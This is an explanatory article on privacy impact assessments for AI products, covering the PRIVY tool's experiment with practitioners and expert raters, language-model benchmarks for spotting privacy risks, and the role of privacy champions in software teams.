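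Ireland's Data Protection Commission is better placed than most to see such near misses. Companies can voluntarily show its supervisors a product before they start processing personal data, and the regulator tries to influence the design and identify serious risks before the European launch. Its dealings with companies over AI increased significantly between 2021 and 2025. The regulator has an interest in presenting this work as effective, but it can compare a company's first proposal with the product it released. It could also ask whether the team had missed a problem or had known about it and left it alone. Anonymised records of even a few dozen such products would show more about how barriers lead to harm than another round of interviews.

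## A tested aid: guided privacy assessment for non-experts

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) might have kept the designer's worry about the chemotherapy from being lost, because someone would have had to write down what could go wrong and what the team planned to do about it. But *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams* (2024), a survey of 362 people in 23 countries, found little use of PIAs in software development. The work usually falls to privacy experts, who are scarce.

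Demand for privacy assessments is also growing. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), an interview study with 26 privacy professionals, notes that the EU's AI Act calls for data protection assessments from organisations that use certain high-risk systems, on top of the GDPR's requirement. If non-experts could write a decent first version, experts would have more time for the hard cases. PRIVY, the tool Lee and colleagues presented in 2026, is meant to make this possible.

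### Why beginners struggle with standard assessments

*PrivacyAkinator* reports a study, done before the tool was built, in which researchers watched 12 beginners, most of them undergraduates, attempt a privacy assessment with NIST's standard worksheets. Each had a short training session and up to two hours to assess one well-known product, such as a Zoom feature that reported which attendees had stopped paying attention.

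Many participants used up their concentration early. One spent ten minutes on how the Zoom feature collects data, then rushed through the rest and missed the possibility that data would go to third parties. He also forgot to include a notice to attendees, although he knew it mattered, saying "it slipped my mind". Others didn't understand the forms, including one who couldn't tell "transformation" of data from "transfer".

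Participants also struggled with scoring. Two people who assessed the same product scored the loss of autonomy from surveillance at 7 and 26. For another product, participants' risk scores ranged from 152 to 739. The worksheets did not show which scores required action.

Working practitioners would probably do better than students, but they too would find few good examples to copy, because experts write PIAs for other experts. In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied 73 assessments published by US federal agencies. The passages on risks and mitigations scored below 30 out of 100 on a standard readability formula, which counts as very difficult to read.

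### How PRIVY works

Lee and colleagues first tried a prototype with 11 practitioners, who wanted the tool to tie each risk to a specific feature, help them prioritise risks and suggest what to do next. The finished tool, PRIVY, has two versions with the same steps. One is a Google Doc template that includes the 12-type taxonomy of AI privacy risks. The other is a web page where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model offers suggestions as the user works.

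The researchers' own example is a meeting assistant that summarises calls. Here is how the designer might have taken hers through the steps.

| Step | What the user does | Possible entry for the meeting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Describes its purpose and the data it needs | Sends summaries of calls, and needs audio and the invitation list |
| Use cases | Lists intended and unintended uses, and who would gain from each | An absent colleague catches up, or a manager checks who spoke least |
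| AI capabilities and data needs | Sets out what the AI must do and what that takes | Attribute remarks to speakers, which takes each caller's voice and name |
| Risks | Picks risk types, describes how each could arise and names the people affected | Disclosure, because a director who missed the call reads about an employee's chemotherapy |
| Severity | Rates each risk's relevance and severity as high, medium or low, then ranks the risks | High on both, ranked first |
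| Mitigations | Plans measures and rates her own confidence in them | The host chooses who receives the summary |

PRIVY then compiles the entries into a report that she can share through a link.

The order of the steps matters. Listing use cases brings up the absent director, because the list includes a colleague who wasn't on the call, but answering the privacy review's questions about collection, storage and access does not.

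In the language-model version, GPT-4.1 proposes use cases, drafts the summary of capabilities and writes one example of each of the 12 risk types for the product. Users must rate a suggested risk before adding it to the report, a step meant to keep them from accepting every suggestion. For mitigations, the model generates only questions, such as how the product could let people limit or delete the data it collects.

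Lee and colleagues based these questions on the awareness, motivation and ability framework, applied here to the product's users. The template, for instance, has the practitioner consider how the design could make users more aware of a risk or better able to manage it. A weakness of such questions is that they lead more naturally to notices and settings, which leave users to manage the risk, than to asking whether the summary needs to mention anyone's health at all. Some participants still questioned what a product needed, and one pointed out that it might not need constant access to the camera and microphone.

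### The experiment

Lee and colleagues recruited 24 practitioners through their professional networks, 20 in the United States and four in the UK. None was a privacy expert, though four called themselves knowledgeable about privacy and two were security engineers. They randomly assigned each person to one version of PRIVY and one of two product ideas, either the meeting assistant or a social media feature that uses instructions such as "+friends in music groups, -relatives" to work out who should see a post.

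Participants had 25 minutes to identify the three risks they thought most important and 15 minutes to plan mitigations. They produced 24 reports covering 72 risks. Thirteen privacy experts, ten from industry and three from academia, then rated four reports each without knowing which version the participants had used. The experts marked their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

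| What the experts rated | Language-model version | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the risk to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| Severity of the risk if it happened | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| Whether the plan addresses the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| Whether the plan is a good starting point for the team | 4.69 | 3.42 |
| Whether the plan is specific to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| Whether the plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

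The language-model version did better on every measure. The template users' mitigation plans scored below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so experts on average leaned slightly towards disagreeing that the plans were good. The paper's abstract says PRIVY helps practitioners produce assessments that experts considered high quality. That is a fair description of the language-model version and of the risks that template users found, but not of the template users' mitigation plans.

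The severity scores are harder to interpret than the others. Experts rated how much harm a risk could do if it happened, so a dramatic description, which a language model can easily write, would score well even if the event was unlikely.

Lee and colleagues analysed ratings of each report's overall quality with ordinal logistic regression, a method for ratings that have an order but no fixed distance between steps. It estimates how the version changes the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

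The coefficient for the language-model version was 2.45 in log-odds, which gives an odds ratio of e^2.45, or about 11.6. If an expert had a 20% chance of giving a template report a 5 or 6, the odds would be 0.25. For a language-model report, the odds would be 0.25 × 11.6 = 2.9, a probability of 74%. So the experts were much more likely to approve of the language-model reports, but not 11.6 times as likely.

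The figure is also imprecise. The published p-value is below 0.001, so by the usual approximation the 95% confidence interval starts at 2.7 or higher, but it could extend as high as 50. The experts gave 52 ratings to only 24 reports. For ratings of a whole report, the analysis adjusted for differences between experts but apparently not for two or three of them having read the same report, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The language-model version still very likely has a real advantage.

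The practitioners noticed no such difference. On a standard usability scale that runs to 100, they gave the language-model version 76.0 and the template 75.6, and they rated neither as significantly more useful. With 12 people in each group, the true usability gap could be about 14 points in either direction, so the versions may not be equally easy to use. But if people can't tell that a tool has given them a much better report, they may not be good judges of their own reports.

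Practitioners also seemed more confident in their mitigation plans than the experts were. They rated their plans as effective for 56 of the 72 risks (78%), while the experts' average rating of whether the plans addressed the risks was 3.86, just short of "slightly agree". The size of the gap is uncertain because the two groups answered differently worded questions. A team that overrates its own plan may see no reason to show it to an expert.

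### Better reports or better-informed people?

Every group in the experiment had the taxonomy and the sequence of steps, so the results show what the language model added but not how PRIVY compares with working unaided. The researchers' broader claim that both versions help is based on the experts' ratings and on what participants said afterwards.

The test of *PrivacyAkinator* came closer to a comparison with ordinary practice. Its 24 participants each used both the tool and a NIST worksheet. They covered 42.6% of the key design decisions in an average of 36 minutes with the worksheet, and 89.3% in 10 minutes with the tool. However, the tool drew on 10,000 news articles about privacy, and the test used products from well-known controversies, so the tool may have had an advantage.

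Both studies also measured the finished document, which the software had partly written. In PRIVY, some participants pasted in the model's risk descriptions unchanged. The experts didn't know which version each report came from, but some may have recognised a model's prose, and clear writing can make the ideas in it look better. To measure learning, the researchers would have had to ask participants to assess another product without the tool. Their closest measure was participants' ratings of the product's benefits and risks before and after the session. Ten of the 24 saw more risk or less benefit afterwards.

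Zheng and colleagues, who include Hao-Ping Lee, PRIVY's lead author, tested whether language models could identify privacy risks without a practitioner. They gave five models the system descriptions from the 73 federal assessments and compared the risks each model listed with those the agencies had documented. The best model, GPT-5.4 mini, found 42% of the documented risks, and 44% of the risks it suggested matched a documented one. The researchers concluded that language models are not yet suitable for automating formal PIAs.

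That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because all five models were small or mid-sized and much stronger ones exist. The scoring also counted a sensible risk as wrong if the agency had left it out. The pattern of mistakes is more useful. The models missed 31% of the risks about security and unauthorised access, but 91% of those about people being unable to see, correct or challenge the information an agency holds about them. The practitioners interviewed in 2024 also thought of security first, so a practitioner and a model working together could easily miss the same risks.

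PRIVY partly guards against this by having the model write an example of every risk type, including exclusion (leaving people without notice or a say). Four of the seven experts who assessed the meeting assistant put exclusion among the three risks most in need of attention. Only two of the 12 reports by practitioners on that product included it. Both came from the language-model version, but these numbers are too small to prove anything.

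This process might also have left out the designer's concern. All seven experts chose surveillance as a top risk for the meeting assistant, but only one expert and one of the 12 practitioners chose disclosure. Four practitioners chose exposure, which some people would say covers a revealed illness. Even so, participants could list only three risks, so they might leave out a leak to an absent director in favour of the more obvious worry that the product records everyone.

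The setting probably made the task easier than it would be at work. Participants assessed somebody else's idea from a few sentences, with no launch date and no work of their own to defend. They also didn't have to find out where the data went. PRIVY can work only with what the user enters, so an engineer who doesn't know that another team has copied the transcripts won't list that risk. One participant said this was the main difficulty in real products, because an outside supplier may use people's data without the team knowing. But real teams could spend days on an assessment and consult colleagues, so the 40-minute test may also understate what the tool can do.

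### What the tool did not change

Participants said a better report would not give them more power. One told Lee and colleagues it was "ultimately up to leadership" whether to act on a risk, engineer around it or release the feature regardless. A product designer could imagine their boss replying that privacy was not the first priority.

Another participant thought that if developers used PRIVY, "none of these reports would reach leadership", because nobody wants to get into trouble by admitting they missed something. Only one person said this, but the reasoning would apply to anyone whose managers treat a reported problem as a personal failure. Writing the report while the product is still an idea might help, because there is no past mistake to expose.

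Participants also worried about relying too much on the model. One warned that a less experienced colleague might look at a suggestion, think "sure, this looks good, and accept". Two made a point of identifying risks themselves before reading the model's suggestions. A user of PrivacyAkinator said that answering ready-made questions made you "shut off the thinking part of your brain".

*Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) presents PRIVY's ratings and open questions as a way to keep users thinking. This is plausible, but in the evaluation it describes, experts judged only the finished reports, which could be excellent even if users had stopped thinking. The risk that users stop thinking may grow as models improve, since people have less reason to check text that is usually right.

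Lee and colleagues say PRIVY helps overcome the awareness, motivation and ability barriers. The evidence is strongest for awareness, because participants described specific risks they had overlooked until the tool prompted them. It is weakest for motivation. One participant enjoyed the "hacker mentality" of trying to break a product, but that was in a paid session with no competing work, and an engineer with a deadline may enjoy it less.

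### Follow-up since the experiment

At a policy conference in February 2026, Lee and colleagues said PRIVY should empower non-experts "rather than replace expert privacy review". They also suggested that regulators could combine many PRIVY reports to identify recurring risks. That would work only if companies were willing to share the reports, and companies have the same reason as a nervous developer to keep a list of their own oversights private.

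In *Envisioning and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Consumer-Facing AI Product Concepts*, a talk at the privacy engineering conference PEPR in June, Lee (2026) proposed that teams use PRIVY to write a "first draft" before involving experts. The ratings suit this role quite well, since the experts scored the language-model version's plans higher as a starting point for discussion (4.69) than for addressing the risks (4.37).

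It is less certain that drafts would save experts time. ISACA's survey found that privacy teams are already small. If every product team sent them a fluent report with three risks, they might spend less time on each product but have many more products to read about. Neither talk reported a product team using PRIVY on its own product, and nobody appears to have published a field trial by December 2026.

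### Privacy champions

A report also needs someone to argue for it. Some companies rely on privacy champions, members of a product team who promote privacy among their colleagues, often without an official role. In *Privacy Champions in Software Teams*, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) interviewed 12 champions, mostly in North America and Europe. They looked for participants by asking people to nominate colleagues.

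Ten of the 12 had personal reasons for the work. Several saw privacy as a human right, and one traced their commitment to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about government surveillance. Eleven met indifference or hostility from colleagues, and nine described conflicts with performance, cost or deadlines. Eight said that privacy is hard to measure. One couldn't tell engineers whether hiding each user in a group of three people was enough or whether the group should have 100.

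Ten of the champions favoured raising privacy in design and code reviews, where a colleague has a real decision to make. Some found simple open questions, such as what the team could learn about a user from the data, more useful than compliance checklists or the scoring scales in PIAs. Asking that question might well have brought up the chemotherapy. Champions also thought developers learned more from reviews than from general training, which fits the complaints about annual courses.

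One champion argued against shaming or punishing developers, because they then focus on keeping their team out of trouble with the privacy team. One of PRIVY's users described the same fear from the developer's side. A champion who sits with the team may be able to deal with a mistake before it is reported to management, which is good for candour but could leave managers unaware of how often mistakes happen.

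Lee and colleagues hope that tools like PRIVY will turn ordinary practitioners into privacy champions. A single session seems unlikely to do that, because the people Tahaei and colleagues interviewed had often formed their convictions through years of work or personal experience. A session could more easily help someone who already cares about privacy. *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* (2022) recommends that companies give champions standard privacy procedures to point to, and a structured report on the team's own product would give them something similar to use in meetings.

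The effect of champions on products has not been measured. Tahaei and colleagues relied on the champions' own judgement of what works, and did not compare teams with and without a champion. Formal programmes also seem hard to sustain. *Field Report*, which collects the views of senior privacy leaders, reports that only 6% of teams have a well-established programme and that engagement declines over time, though its published summary gives no sample size.

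The interviews suggest that one cause is poor reward for privacy work. A software engineer who promoted privacy said that it was "not part of my job" and brought little recognition or pay. The same engineer had left an earlier employer over privacy concerns about a project. Tahaei and colleagues recommend promotions and fair pay for the extra work. Without them, a company is asking its most committed people to do more work for little reward, and some will eventually stop.
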